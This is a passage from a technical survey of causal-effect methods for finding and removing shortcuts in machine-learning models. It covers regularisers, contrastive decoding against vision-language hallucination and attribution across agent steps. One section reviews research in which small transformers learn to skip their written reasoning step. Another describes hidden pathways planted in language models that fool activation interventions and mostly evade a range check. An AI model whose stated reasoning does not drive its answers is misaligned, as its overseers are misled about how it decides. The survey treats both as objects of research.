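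It is less obvious why the method should work. If people in the training data prefer longer responses, length helps to predict their choices. Training then removes information about length from the non-causal part, but the ordinary loss is lower if the causal part keeps it. The main safeguard is a limit on how much information the causal part can hold. That limit favours whatever predicts people's choices with the least information, and length requires very little.

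## Controlled experiments with planted shortcuts

When researchers write the equations that generate the data and plant a shortcut in them, they know how much each path contributes, which benchmarks built from natural data rarely reveal. They can then compare an estimated effect with its true value. They can also test a remedy separately from the estimation method by giving it the true value.

### Penalties on a planted shortcut

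Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025), in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, tested regularisers, which are terms that researchers add to a training loss to keep some of a model's weights small. The outcome in their artificial data has four causes, which vary independently:

Y = 4C₁ − 0.5C₂ + U₁ + 2U₂

C₁ and C₂ are known concepts, features that an expert has identified as causes of the outcome Y. U₁ and U₂ are unknown concepts, which also cause Y but reach the model in an unlabelled mixture with the shortcut S. S has no effect on Y. It follows one of three formulas in the training data and is random in the test data.

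| Source of the shortcut | Formula in training | Penalties that removed it from a linear model |
|---|---|---|
| Known concepts | S = 1.5C₁ − 0.5C₂ | All four |
| Mostly unknown concepts | S = −0.5C₂ + U₁ + 2U₂ | Causal effect only |
| The outcome itself | S = Y + noise | Causal effect only |

Two of the four penalties, L1 and L2, apply only to the weights on the unknown concepts and the shortcut. L1 sums their absolute values and L2 sums their squares. EYE, a method that favours features experts trust, combines both kinds of penalty and also covers the known concepts. The causal-effect penalty divides each squared weight by the variable's estimated effect on the outcome, so it heavily penalises weights on variables with almost no effect.

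Hong and colleagues tracked the shortcut's influence during training by giving the model 100 random values of S after each epoch and taking the standard deviation of its outputs. The standard deviation is zero if the model ignores S. Because changing S doesn't change any of the other inputs, the standard deviation measures both the total effect and the direct effect.

L1 and L2 easily remove a shortcut based on known concepts, because the model can move weight from S to C₁ and C₂ without any loss. They fail when the shortcut is based on unknown concepts. Substituting that shortcut's formula into the equation for Y gives Y = 4C₁ + S, so a model that uses the shortcut fits the training data perfectly. It also has a smaller L1 penalty. When S is scaled to the same spread as the other variables, its weight is 2.3, while the weights on U₁ and U₂ add up to 3. The solution with the smallest L2 penalty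 splits the weight about equally between the shortcut and the true causes. These figures follow from the published formulas. Hong and colleagues observed both patterns, and found that L1, L2 and EYE made the model more dependent on S than it was without a penalty.

They blame the failure with S = Y + noise on the strong correlation between the shortcut and the outcome. But the published equation for Y has no noise term, so the four causes predict Y perfectly and S adds no information. A fully trained model should give S almost no weight, even with a weak penalty. Training probably stopped before the model had moved its weight to the causes, which takes a long time when a shortcut follows the outcome so closely.

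In another experiment, they varied the correlation between the shortcut and an unknown concept. The table gives the mean squared error on the test data:

| Correlation in training | No penalty | L1 | L2 | EYE | Causal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.04 | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 1.57 | 0.00 |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 1.32 | 4.30 | 0.00 |
| 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 1.48 | 5.89 | 0.00 |

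L2 and EYE did worse than no penalty at correlations of 0.15 and above. L1 helped up to 0.33, but not beyond. The error on the training data never exceeded 0.00003, so a developer would have seen no sign of the problem during training.

The penalties were even less effective in a neural network, where they failed even on the shortcut that comes from known concepts. Hong and colleagues penalised only the network's first layer, and later layers can magnify a signal that the first layer has made small. The team also planted shortcuts in real datasets. The penalties worked on handwritten digits whose colour indicated the label. On MultiNLI, where the shortcut was negation words, penalties strong enough to reduce the shortcut's influence also made the predictions worse.

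### When the estimate is wrong

The causal-effect penalty had an advantage in these tests because Hong and colleagues set the effects by hand, at 0.001 for the shortcut and 1 for everything else. They wanted to test the penalty separately from the method for estimating effects. The results therefore show that the penalty works when someone already knows which variable is the shortcut.

Kumar, Deshpande and Sharma (2023), who introduced the method in *Causal Effect Regularization*, also tested how accurately it estimates a shortcut's effect. They planted shortcuts with a true effect of zero and varied how often each agreed with its correlated variable, from 50% (no correlation) to 99%. The estimates were least accurate when the correlation was strongest. In artificial sentences, one estimator's result rose from 0.00 to 0.15 when the data included the common cause behind the correlation, and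 from 0.06 to 0.70 when they didn't. On rotated digits, it rose from −0.01 to 0.31.

The formulas of Hong and colleagues can be used to estimate roughly how much weight such errors would leave on a shortcut. For the shortcut based mostly on unknown concepts, the calculation assumes that the model puts a share t of the available weight on S and 1 − t on the causes that S can replace. If S has an estimated effect of e and each cause has an estimated effect of 1, the penalty is proportional to (1 − t)² + t²/e, which is smallest at t = e/(1 + e). An estimate of 0.001 for S leaves 0.1% of the weight on the shortcut, while 0.15 leaves 13% and 0.70 leaves 41%.

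Kumar and colleagues are more optimistic. They prove that in a simple linear case the estimates need only rank the true causes far enough above the shortcuts, provided that the penalty is strong and the model's features separate the two cleanly. This result doesn't extend to a weak penalty on squared weights. In the calculation above, an estimate of 0.70 ranks the shortcut below the causes, but the shortcut keeps much of its weight. For classifiers in general, Kumar and colleagues' loss trains the model's response to each attribute to match the estimate, so an estimate of 0.70 would teach the model to respond to an attribute that has no effect. Even so, their method made classifiers less sensitive to the shortcut than ordinary training did, including at high correlations.

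### Learning to skip a written step

In *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026), Wang, Alazali and Zhong trained small transformers on sums with one written step, such as

2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

The arithmetic is modulo 97, so numbers return to 0 after 96. The prompt is the input and the written step is the mediator. A faithful model computes the answer from the written step, while an unfaithful one gets it from the prompt through the direct path.

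The researchers corrupted some of the 2 million training examples. They replaced one of the two numbers in the multiplication with a random number with probability ε₁, and the product in the written step with probability ε₂. The final answer stayed correct for the original problem. After training, they replaced the product in the model's own written step with a random number and measured how often its preferred answer stayed the same. This "interventional non-flip rate" is near 0 if the answer depends on the step and near 1 if the model ignores the step. They also measured how often the model reached the right answer after writing a wrong step.

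The experiments used prompt noise of 1%, 10%, 30% and 50%, and step noise from 0.1% to 90%. At each level of prompt noise, both measures stayed near zero until the step noise passed a threshold, and then rose sharply. With 1% prompt noise and 10% step noise, the model changed its method during training. It first relied on the written step, and was right about 90% of the time. It then went through a period of giving nearly equal probabilities to all answers whenever the prompt and the step disagreed. Finally, it skipped the step and relied on the prompt, which is the more accurate strategy on these data, and was right about 99% of the time.

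A model trained on clean data could do equally well from the prompt alone, so it is less obvious why it uses the step at all. Wang and colleagues suggest that training favours the simpler calculation, and getting the answer takes one operation from the step but two from the prompt. When they made the prompt harder, models began to skip the step only at higher levels of noise in it.

They then planted a feature that helps to predict the answer. The sums took the form (a − b) × c → d × c → answer, with a modulus such as 38, and the shortcut was a value of c equal to 0, 2 or half the modulus. According to the paper, the answer is then very likely to be 0. With 1% prompt noise and 10% step noise, the measures pointed to more skipping on these prompts than on the full test set. (One sentence in the paper gives the opposite direction for the non-flip rate, but this conflicts with its definition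 and with the other measures.)

This comparison is weaker than it looks, because a model that followed every written step exactly would show the same pattern. If c is 0, the answer is always 0, so replacing the number in the written step can't change it. If c is 19, the replacement changes the answer only half the time. If c is 2, the replacement nearly always changes the answer, but the answer is 0 in only one of 19 sums, so that value is hardly a shortcut. Averaged over the three values, such a model would have a non-flip rate of about 52%, compared with about 8% on the full test set. These baselines are not in the paper, and only a rate above them would be evidence of skipping. The main experiment doesn't have this problem, because any change to the product there changes the answer that follows from it.

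### Checking effects on a chain of decisions

An agent is a system in which a model takes a series of steps, such as searching for documents and calling software tools. When a run fails, its developers want to know which step was responsible. Shah's *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) answers this by redrawing one step from the choices the agent might have made and measuring how the outcome changes. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, tested this kind of estimate on a planted chain of four steps, each with the value 0 or 1. Steps a₀ and a₂ are coin flips that affect nothing. The retrieval, a₁, is a coin flip that matters. The tool call, a₃, copies a₁ with probability 0.9 and otherwise does the opposite. The outcome is

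y = 0.5a₁ + 0.5a₃

Mahale worked out the true effects by hand before running any code. The values below are for a run in which the retrieval and the tool call were both 1, so y was also 1:

| Step redrawn | Total effect, fresh randomness | Total effect, same randomness | Direct effect | Mediated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₀, no influence | −0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a₁, retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
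| a₂, no influence | −0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a₃, tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |

Redrawing the retrieval changes it to 0 half the time. If the tool call changes with it, the average outcome falls from 1 to 0.5, and this drop of 0.5 is the total effect. If the tool call stays at 1, the average falls to 0.75, and this drop of 0.25 is the direct effect. With the actual run as the reference, these are the TE and NDE defined earlier, and the mediated effect is the TIE.

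If the later steps run again with fresh randomness, a₀ appears as important as the retrieval, because the retrieval gets redrawn too. Mahale proves that the two effects are then equal on every run of this chain. Reusing the original run's random numbers removes a₀'s false effect.

The program computes the mediated effect by subtracting the direct effect from the total effect. An earlier version of the paper reported, as a check, that the two parts added up to the total with an error of about 0.00000000000000006. Mahale withdrew this figure because the parts add up by construction, and the error measures only the computer's rounding. If a fault in the program made the direct effect −0.40 instead of −0.25, the mediated effect would become −0.10 and the total would still be −0.50. The total and direct effects each matched values worked out by hand, which was the informative check. Checking the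 sum would be equally uninformative for the TIE and MIE of any network, since both are defined as remainders.

A total effect of zero, even when estimated correctly, doesn't prove that a step or a suspected shortcut has no influence. In about one run in ten, the tool call does the opposite of the retrieval. In these runs, changing the retrieval while keeping the random numbers the same raises one half of the outcome and lowers the other by the same amount. The total effect is then exactly zero, although the direct effect still has a size of 0.25.

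The direct effect also has a weakness. It keeps the tool call at 1 after the retrieval has changed to 0, a combination the agent would produce only 10% of the time. Mahale recommends reporting this probability separately for cases in which the redrawn step changed, because the average over all cases is always 50%, however closely the tool call follows the retrieval.

Shah's rule names the latest step whose effect is clearly not zero as the responsible one. It chose the tool call in all 60 runs of the chain, but in 52 of them the retrieval had the largest total effect with the same randomness. Mahale doesn't call either answer wrong. The rule identifies the point at which the outcome was settled, while the largest total effect identifies the step whose choice made the difference. Even someone who knew every true effect would still have to choose which of the two to look for.

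### From small models to larger ones

These experiments involve a handful of variables or steps, and the researchers already knew where the shortcut was. A large model has no input labelled S, and its shortcuts may be combinations of features that nobody has named. In the arithmetic experiments, three training sets drawn from the same distribution led to different final behaviour, and a five-layer model moved to skipping steps much faster than a three-layer one. Wang and colleagues trained only on next-word prediction, without the reinforcement learning that developers use for reasoning models, so their noise thresholds can't predict when a full-size model would skip its steps. Mahale planned a test on a working agent system but had no access to one.

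Researchers can plant pathways in larger models, though. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* describes hidden pathways that researchers added to four pretrained language models with up to 7 billion parameters. No test prompt activates these pathways, so the models behave as before, but intervening on the models' internal activations can activate them. The researchers could switch the pathways off to see exactly which interventions had depended on them.

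One task was to choose "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that". The researchers used a standard method to search for a change in the activations that would switch the answer. When the planted pathways pushed individual neurons outside their usual range, 81–100% of the method's successes came mainly through those pathways. Measuring the distance between altered and natural activations did not reveal these cases, and two common distance measures did worse than chance on this task.

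A check on the later layers did better. It limits each neuron to the range seen in ordinary runs and measures how much of the decision disappears. It caught 80–94% of the false successes when the planted pathway drove neurons out of range, but at most 2.6% when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural. In the unmodified models, the check flagged at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions. This suggests that those successes rarely depend on pathways that drive neurons out of range, but nobody yet knows how often large models contain pathways that stay within range, which the check almost always misses.

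## Re-tests of subtraction in large vision-language models

Large vision-language models have no question-only branch to subtract, so researchers run the whole model on a corrupted version of the input and subtract those scores instead. This method, called contrastive decoding, is usually used to reduce object hallucination, in which a model mentions something that isn't in the picture, such as a surfboard in a beach scene without one.

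### How contrastive decoding scores a word

The best-known version is visual contrastive decoding (VCD), which Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*. It adds random noise to the picture and scores each possible next word by

(1 + α) · z(real picture) − α · z(noised picture)

where z is the word's logit and α is the strength of the correction, usually 1. Rearranging gives

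z(real picture) + α · [z(real picture) − z(noised picture)]

Both runs use the same question and the same words written so far, so the bracketed term resembles TIE, with a noised picture as the reference. But as with a blank picture, the question affects the output through every path in both runs, so the subtraction removes more than the question's direct effect.

CF-VQA also ranks answers by TIE alone, while contrastive decoding adds α times the difference to the ordinary score. In the earlier banana example, "yellow" scores 4.0 and "green" scores 3.5, with differences of 1.0 and 2.5. With α = 1, the final scores are 5.0 and 6.0, so the model answers "green". If α is below one third, it still answers "yellow".

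The method assumes that when an image is unclear, a model relies more on patterns it learned in training. Leng and colleagues illustrated this with a picture of a black banana. As they added noise to the picture, "black" became less probable, and the model came to favour "yellow" and "green". Noise also made models more likely to hallucinate objects that are common in the training pictures, or that often appear with the objects in view, such as things usually found near a dining table.

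Two variants produce the distorted output differently. Instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) keeps the picture and puts a misleading instruction before the prompt. The difference between the two outputs therefore measures the effect of the instruction and no longer resembles TIE for the picture. Self-introspective decoding (SID) changes neither the picture nor the prompt, but after the early layers it keeps only the parts of the picture that seem least important.

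### The plausibility cut-off

The run on the noised picture also reflects grammar and common sense, so subtracting it can favor nonsensical words. To prevent this, Leng and colleagues exclude any word whose probability in the ordinary run is less than β times that of the most likely word, with β usually 0.1. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) describes a model that is asked whether a picture contains a cell phone and gives "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%. With β at 0.1, the cut-off is 9.12%, which excludes "yes".

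The effect of the cut-off depends on how the model picks its words. Sampling draws a word at random according to the probabilities, so without the cut-off the model would wrongly answer "yes" about one time in eleven. With greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely word, the model would answer "no" with or without the cut-off. Leng and colleagues used sampling for both VCD and the untreated model. They reported gains of up to 7.4 points in F1, which combines precision and recall, on the POPE benchmark.

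POPE is a set of questions about whether a named object is in a picture, and the right answer to half of them is "yes". The absent objects are chosen at random, from popular objects, or from objects that often appear with those in the picture (the adversarial setting). The pictures come from three collections, including COCO and GQA.

### Two methods with causal graphs

Contrastive decoding doesn't require a causal graph, but some later methods start from one. Li, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Treble Counterfactual VLMs*, drew direct paths from text to answer and from picture to answer, and a third path on which the model first fuses text and picture. They attribute hallucination to the direct paths. Their "natural direct effect" of the picture is

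Y(t, v, F(t, v)) − Y(t, v*, F(t, v*))

where t is the text, v the real picture, v* an altered one and F the fused knowledge. But F changes along with the picture, so in the terms used here this is a total effect of the picture with the text held fixed. Subtracting it would also remove what the picture contributes through fusion, which is the path they want to keep. Their formula for text has the same problem.

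Li and colleagues change the model's internal values rather than its final scores. To estimate the picture's effect, they mask random parts of a picture several times, average the internal values for the masked copies and subtract those for the intact picture. To estimate the text's effect, they use a GPT model to add hallucinations to captions, then measure how the internal values change. For a third, "cross-modality" effect, they compare a black picture with no picture. They collect each kind of difference over 50 examples and find the direction along which the differences vary most. At test time, they add a fixed multiple of these directions to the internal values.

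Every input therefore gets the same adjustment, and the method doesn't run a counterfactual for each picture. The direction of the adjustment is also unclear from the formulas. The text difference is hallucinated minus original, so adding it should encourage hallucination, but a direction found this way can equally well point the opposite way.

On POPE, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy rose from 83.49% to 89.10% with random objects, from 79.98% to 87.53% with popular ones and from 76.03% to 81.70% with adversarial ones. InstructBLIP gained 3.9 to 8.4 points. On MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 open questions whose answers are graded by a GPT model, LLaVA-1.5's hallucination rate fell from 64.58% to 45.83%. With 25 or 100 examples instead of 50, the rate was about 50%.

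In *Beyond Spurious Signals*, Wu, Huang and Wu (2025) worked on detecting sarcasm and sentiment in posts with text and pictures. In their sarcasm data, posts with the word "weather" or pictures of ceramic mugs were often labeled "sarcastic". Their graph splits both text and picture into a meaningful part and a spurious part, each with its own path to the answer.

To isolate the spurious part of a text, they have a model find the words that carry the meaning and mask them. For pictures, they use attention to find and alter the important regions. The model then runs on the full post, on the leftover text without a picture, and on the leftover picture without text. Their simplest correction is

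p₀ − α · pᵢ − β · pₜ

where p₀, pᵢ and pₜ are the class probabilities from the full post, the leftover picture and the leftover text. They choose α and β on validation data. Wu and colleagues describe the result as a natural direct effect of the meaningful content. Since the subtracted runs keep the spurious part real and remove the meaningful part, it is closer to a total direct effect, which includes the interaction.

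They also tried training on the leftovers with the wrong label as the target. If a mug usually accompanies sarcasm, the model learns to answer "not sarcastic" when it sees only the mug. A model that ignored the mug would favor neither answer, so this training can reverse a shortcut rather than remove it, as some methods did on VQA-CP. Their full method trains separate "expert" models for text and picture, and a router that selects which experts to use for each post. It adds the experts' outputs to those of an ordinary model, so it no longer subtracts anything at test time.

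| Method | Sarcasm, Qwen2-VL | Sarcasm, InternVL2.5 | Sentiment, Qwen2-VL | Sentiment, InternVL2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 86.74% | 85.76% | 69.79% | 71.02% |
| Subtraction at test time | 87.68% | 86.34% | 71.46% | 71.52% |
| Training on leftovers | 88.13% | 86.26% | 70.79% | 71.52% |
| Experts with router | 88.42% | 86.84% | 72.08% | 71.86% |

Repeated runs typically varied by 0.3 to 0.9 points, and several of these gains are close to that size. Wu and colleagues also used the datasets' standard tests rather than shifted ones, so higher accuracy is weak evidence that a model relies less on shortcuts.

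The router also rarely chose the right kind of correction. In one analysis, 569 of 2,409 posts needed correction by the researchers' criteria, and the router chose the right kind for only 57. With a perfect router, Qwen2-VL's accuracy on sarcasm would have been 92.40%, but no real router could be expected to match that, because the perfect router uses the correct label to choose experts.

### A shift towards "yes"

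Yin and colleagues tested VCD and SID with greedy decoding, which removes the randomness of sampling. They found that both methods mainly changed answers from "no" to "yes". The table shows VCD's results for LLaVA-1.5. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures, using the fact that half of the correct answers are "yes".

| Test and method | Accuracy | "Yes" answers | "Yes" when object present | "Yes" when object absent |
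|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO-Random, greedy | 87.1% | 39.2% | 76.3% | 2.1% |
| COCO-Random, VCD | 88.6% | 46.4% | 85.0% | 7.8% |
| GQA-Adversarial, greedy | 80.9% | 54.0% | 84.9% | 23.1% |
| GQA-Adversarial, VCD | 78.0% | 63.3% | 91.3% | 35.3% |

On COCO-Random, the model answered "yes" too rarely without VCD, so VCD raised accuracy by making it answer "yes" more often. On GQA-Adversarial, the model already answered "yes" too often, and VCD made this worse. In both tests, VCD made the model hallucinate more, because it more often wrongly answered that an object was present, which is the error the method should prevent. Average accuracy over the three COCO settings hardly changed, from 85.5% without VCD to 85.6% with it.

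The reference seems to be the cause. Yin and colleagues found that the model answered "yes" to only 28.2% of the COCO-Random questions from the noised pictures alone. Noise hides objects, which leads the model to answer "no", and subtracting that preference favours "yes". Using a black rectangle as the reference penalises the answer "black" in the same way. On these questions, noise mostly suppressed hallucinations, although Leng and colleagues had expected it to bring them out.

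Yin and colleagues then tried two crude ways to get more "yes" answers. One adds "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt, and the other picks "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" are close. On COCO-Random, these methods scored 87.6% and 89.6%, compared with 88.6% for VCD. Both beat VCD with a larger version of LLaVA-1.5, but on GQA-Adversarial both lowered accuracy, as VCD did. These results show that a gain on POPE is poor evidence of better vision. VCD may still improve some answers by using the picture, because two methods can reach the same accuracy by correcting different errors.

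VCD showed no benefit on other benchmarks. With greedy decoding, it raised the share of captions that mention an absent object from 21.6% to 25.4% and lowered scores on MME, a broad test of perception and reasoning. In *ClearSight* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025), the same researchers report that VCD roughly doubled the time per answer and reduced performance on science questions by 5%. They also report a loss in caption quality, but give it as about 19% in one place and 45% in another.

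### Does the correction track hallucination?

A correction that moves most answers towards "yes" can still be useful, as long as it moves wrong answers less than right ones. Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*. They ran LLaVA-1.5 on 9,000 POPE questions about COCO pictures and kept the "yes" answers. About 260 of these were hallucinations and 3,453 were correct.

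They ranked the answers by how far the correction pushed each one away from "yes" and calculated the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen hallucination ranks above a randomly chosen correct answer. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the table, a positive push is towards "yes". For comparison, the median lead of "yes" over "no" before any correction was 3.16 on the same logit scale.

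| Method | AUC | Average push, hallucinations | Average push, correct answers | Accuracy | Accuracy with the same push for every question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | 0.523 | +3.32 | +3.60 | 85.04% | 86.48% |
| ICD | 0.639 | −0.17 | −0.06 | 85.04% | 84.93% |
| SID | 0.691 | +1.61 | +3.11 | 85.89% | 86.43% |

VCD's AUC was indistinguishable from chance, and VCD pushed 96.5% of the hallucinations further towards "yes". ICD did better than chance, but its shifts were too small to change many answers. SID shifted correct answers more than hallucinations, though it moved both in the same direction on average.

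An AUC near 0.5 could also mean that the test is insensitive. To check this, Bendre and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the model's internal values to estimate whether the object was present, and built an artificial correction from its estimates. This correction had an AUC of about 0.89, so the model contained the information and the test could detect a correction that used it. They also added a small selective push to VCD's push. The test detected the added push at a size of 0.15, while VCD's average push was 3.64.

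The last column of the table comes from another control, in which Bendre and colleagues replaced each method's pushes with their average over all questions. That average contains no information about any particular picture. The replacement improved accuracy for VCD and SID and barely changed it for ICD. The best constant gave 86.86%, compared with 85.49% for greedy decoding and 85.89% for SID, the best contrastive method. A constant only changes how likely the model is to answer "yes", so it is hard to attribute VCD's results to anything beyond that change.

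The case against SID is weaker. Its pushes differed by 1.5 between right and wrong answers, a difference no constant can produce. The comparison with the best constant was also uneven, because the researchers tuned the threshold between "yes" and "no" for the ordinary scores but not for SID's. A fairer test would tune the threshold for both sets of scores on one set of questions and compare the results on another.

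They also report that whether an answer is a hallucination explains less than 3% of the variation in ICD's and SID's pushes. That figure sounds worse than it is because only 7% of the "yes" answers were hallucinations. With so few, even an AUC of 0.69 would typically correspond to about 3%.

Bendre and colleagues attribute the poor selectivity to cancellation. The spoiled run still contains much of the information about whether the object is present, so subtraction removes it. This fits ICD, which doesn't alter the picture: a classifier could predict an object's presence from its spoiled run with an AUC of 0.940. The AUC was 0.777 for VCD, where noise had removed a good deal of that information, so cancellation can't be the whole explanation.

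### Captions, greedy decoding and random noise

Yes-or-no questions are a special case, so Bendre and colleagues also had three models describe 500 COCO pictures. The table shows the share of captions that mention at least one object that isn't in the picture. All the contrastive methods used the cut-off with β = 0.1.

| Method | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4% | 31.2% | 33.5% |
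| Sampling with VCD | 57.2% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
| Sampling with SID | 51.8% | 29.6% | 33.2% |
| Sampling with the cut-off alone | 53.4% | 23.5% | 29.7% |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0% | 22.8% | 29.4% |

Greedy decoding was best for every model and needs no extra computation. The cut-off alone also beat VCD for every model, although VCD includes the same cut-off. Subtracting the noised run therefore seems to have undone some of the cut-off's benefit. The cut-off helps because it excludes unlikely words, which makes sampling more like greedy decoding. Anyone who compares a contrastive method with plain sampling will therefore credit the subtraction with an improvement that comes from the cut-off.

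Yin and colleagues had found something similar on POPE, but their claim that the cut-off explains nearly all the gain is too strong. On COCO-Random with sampling, VCD raised accuracy by 4.2 points, while the cut-off alone raised it by 1.8. The remaining gain probably came from the shift towards "yes", which helps on that test.

Bendre and colleagues also replaced the contrastive adjustment with random numbers that had the same average and spread, and kept the cut-off. LLaVA-1.5 mentioned an absent object in 51.4% of captions with noise matched to VCD, compared with 57.2% with VCD itself, and in 51.5% with noise matched to SID, compared with 51.8% with SID itself. Noise contains no information about the picture, so it was probably the cut-off that reduced hallucination in both cases.

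They also checked whether the adjustment raised or lowered the scores of object names as the model wrote its captions. VCD raised the scores of 61.1% of the real objects that LLaVA-1.5 mentioned and 66.5% of the hallucinated ones. Raised words are overrepresented in this sample, because raising a word's score makes the model more likely to write it. This bias is weaker among the ten highest-scoring candidates at each step, where VCD raised about half of each kind.

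### Later defences and alternatives

In *CONCOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) accept much of this criticism but argue that it doesn't apply equally to all contrastive methods. On yes-or-no questions, VCD and SID increased both correct and false "yes" answers. AvisC, which builds its reference by altering how the model represents the picture, raised correct "yes" answers from 74.36% to 76.02% and lowered false ones from 8.11% to 7.04%. Saying "yes" more often can't produce both changes, but switching from sampling to greedy decoding can. In Yin and colleagues' tests on COCO-Random, that switch raised correct "yes" answers from 73.4% to 76.3% and lowered false ones from 6.2% to 2.1%.

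Chen and colleagues also identified a problem with judging methods by whole captions. Contrastive decoding makes models use more descriptive words, and a caption's wording can affect which objects the model mentions later. When they had a model continue a more descriptive opening that named no extra objects, the share of continuations that mentioned an object absent from the image rose from 20.00% to 31.67%. A method could therefore favour the right object at each step and still produce worse captions.

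Chen and colleagues' own test avoids these problems by having the model choose among five named objects, with no cut-off and no text to continue. For each object, they take the difference between its logits in the ordinary and spoiled runs. They then subtract the average difference for absent objects from the average for present ones. In this report's terms, this compares the TIE-like effect for right answers with the effect for wrong ones. A positive result means a larger α helps the right answers. They found that some methods consistently favour present objects, while others make strong corrections but also introduce more errors. This helps explain why a larger α improves some methods and degrades others.

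The same comparison changes the interpretation of Bendre and colleagues' caption results. They emphasised that the adjustment often raised real and hallucinated objects together, but it can still help separate them if it raises real ones more. Among the ten leading candidates, SID favoured real objects in all three models. For LLaVA-1.5, it raised them by 0.505 on average and lowered hallucinated ones by 0.193. VCD's averages for the two kinds differed by less than 0.1, and in two of the models the difference favoured hallucinated objects. Bendre and colleagues' conclusion that contrastive decoding carries no information about hallucination therefore seems right for VCD but too strong for SID.

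Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?*, use a similar difference to identify words that depend little on the picture, and penalise those words. They compute the reference by replacing the picture's features with zeros. The difference detected hallucinated words in captions with an AUC of 0.588, which they compare favourably with 0.380 for the model's uncertainty and 0.401 for its confidence. But an AUC of 0.380 means that the ranking tends to be backwards, and reversing the uncertainty ranking would give 0.620, which is better than their own measure.

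Zhao and colleagues' full method, SAFE, scored 3.55 on MMHal-Bench, compared with 1.49 for beam search, which keeps several candidate texts and picks the most likely. SAFE scored 3.15 with noise instead of zeros as the reference. They warn that the benchmark is small and depends on a single GPT judge. On POPE's adversarial questions, SAFE was a point less accurate than beam search. They present the difference from the reference as a practical diagnostic, not as an identified causal effect.

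Another response is to improve the reference. *Decoupling Contrastive Decoding* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) argues that noise doesn't reproduce the errors models actually make. The method uses answers that contain hallucinations to train a second version of the component that passes picture features to the language model, then subtracts the scores this version produces. Across a set of general and hallucination benchmarks, VCD lowered LLaVA-1.5's average from 35.69 to 35.30, while the trained reference raised it to 36.59. The gain is small, but a cut-off can't explain it, because the method takes the highest-scoring word without one.

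*ClearSight* replaces subtraction with a direct increase in the model's attention to the image. Yin and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 gives the image little attention in the middle layers, where it combines text and image. They report that increasing this attention brings gains of about 3% on POPE without slowing the model. If the problem is that too little visual information gets through, subtracting a language bias at the end does not fix the cause.

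Published scores can't show which of these methods is best, because they are inconsistent even for VCD. With LLaVA-1.5 on MMHal-Bench, VCD raised the average score from 2.06 to 2.69 in tests by Li and colleagues, but lowered it from 1.54 to 1.33 in tests by Zhao and colleagues and from 1.79 to 1.64 in tests by Chen, Yan and colleagues.

### Do the findings apply to the causal methods?

Neither Yin and colleagues nor Bendre and colleagues tested *Treble Counterfactual VLMs* or *Beyond Spurious Signals*. VCD fails partly because of its noised images, which neither of these two methods uses. But the problems with baselines and thresholds could affect any correction, and the published results allow a rough check for them.

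The main concern with *Treble Counterfactual VLMs* is the baseline. The table compares the paper's POPE results for LLaVA-1.5 with averages of the results Yin and colleagues report for the three picture collections.

| LLaVA-1.5 | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated, in Li and colleagues | 83.5% | 80.0% | 76.0% |
| Sampling, in Yin and colleagues | 84.0% | 80.0% | 76.7% |
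| Greedy, in Yin and colleagues | 88.4% | 85.0% | 81.1% |
| *Treble Counterfactual VLMs* | 89.1% | 87.5% | 81.7% |

The scores without the method resemble those from sampling. When the method is compared with greedy decoding instead, its gains shrink from between 5.6 and 7.6 points to 0.7, 2.5 and 0.6. Part of the remaining gain may come from answering "yes" more often. The method said "yes" for 87% of present objects, compared with 82% for greedy decoding, but false "yes" answers also rose, from about 5% to 9% with random objects and from 19% to 24% with adversarial ones. With popular objects they rose by less than a point, which is the best sign that the method does more than make the model readier to say "yes". These comparisons use results from two papers, so small differences may reflect differences in set-up.

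Li and colleagues add the same directions to every input, much as Bendre and colleagues add a constant to the final scores. That constant affects every question equally, but a fixed change inside the network can affect some pictures more than others as it passes through later layers. Measuring the AUC of the resulting changes would show whether the fixed change affects hallucinations more than correct answers.

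*Beyond Spurious Signals* classifies posts rather than writing text, so the choice between sampling and greedy decoding matters much less. The threshold could still matter, because Wu and colleagues tune the strength of the subtraction on validation data. Before correction, Qwen2-VL found 90.45% of the sarcastic posts, but only 81.14% of the posts it labeled sarcastic were, so it applied the label too often. Subtraction changed these figures to 89.52% and 83.14%, as one would expect from simply making "sarcastic" a little less likely. For InternVL2.5, both figures rose, which a change of threshold would not normally achieve, but each rose by less than one point, within the variation between runs. Subtracting a constant tuned on the same validation data would show how much of the gain depends on the counterfactual inputs.

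## Intervention studies on single paths in reasoning models and robot policies

Researchers can test how one route through a network affects the output by blocking or altering it inside the model. Subtracting scores at the output does not reveal which route produced them. In 2020, Jesse Vig and colleagues tested individual components of GPT-2, an early language model. They gave it openings such as "The nurse said that" and compared the probabilities of "she" and "he". To measure the indirect effect of one neuron or attention head, they kept "nurse" in the text but gave that component the value it had when the text said "man". To measure the direct effect, they changed "nurse" to "man" but kept the component at the value it had for "nurse". A small share of the components accounted for much of the bias.

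Later studies treat a much larger part of the model as the mediator, such as all of its written reasoning or every link between an instruction and an image.

### Two routes from a prompt to an answer

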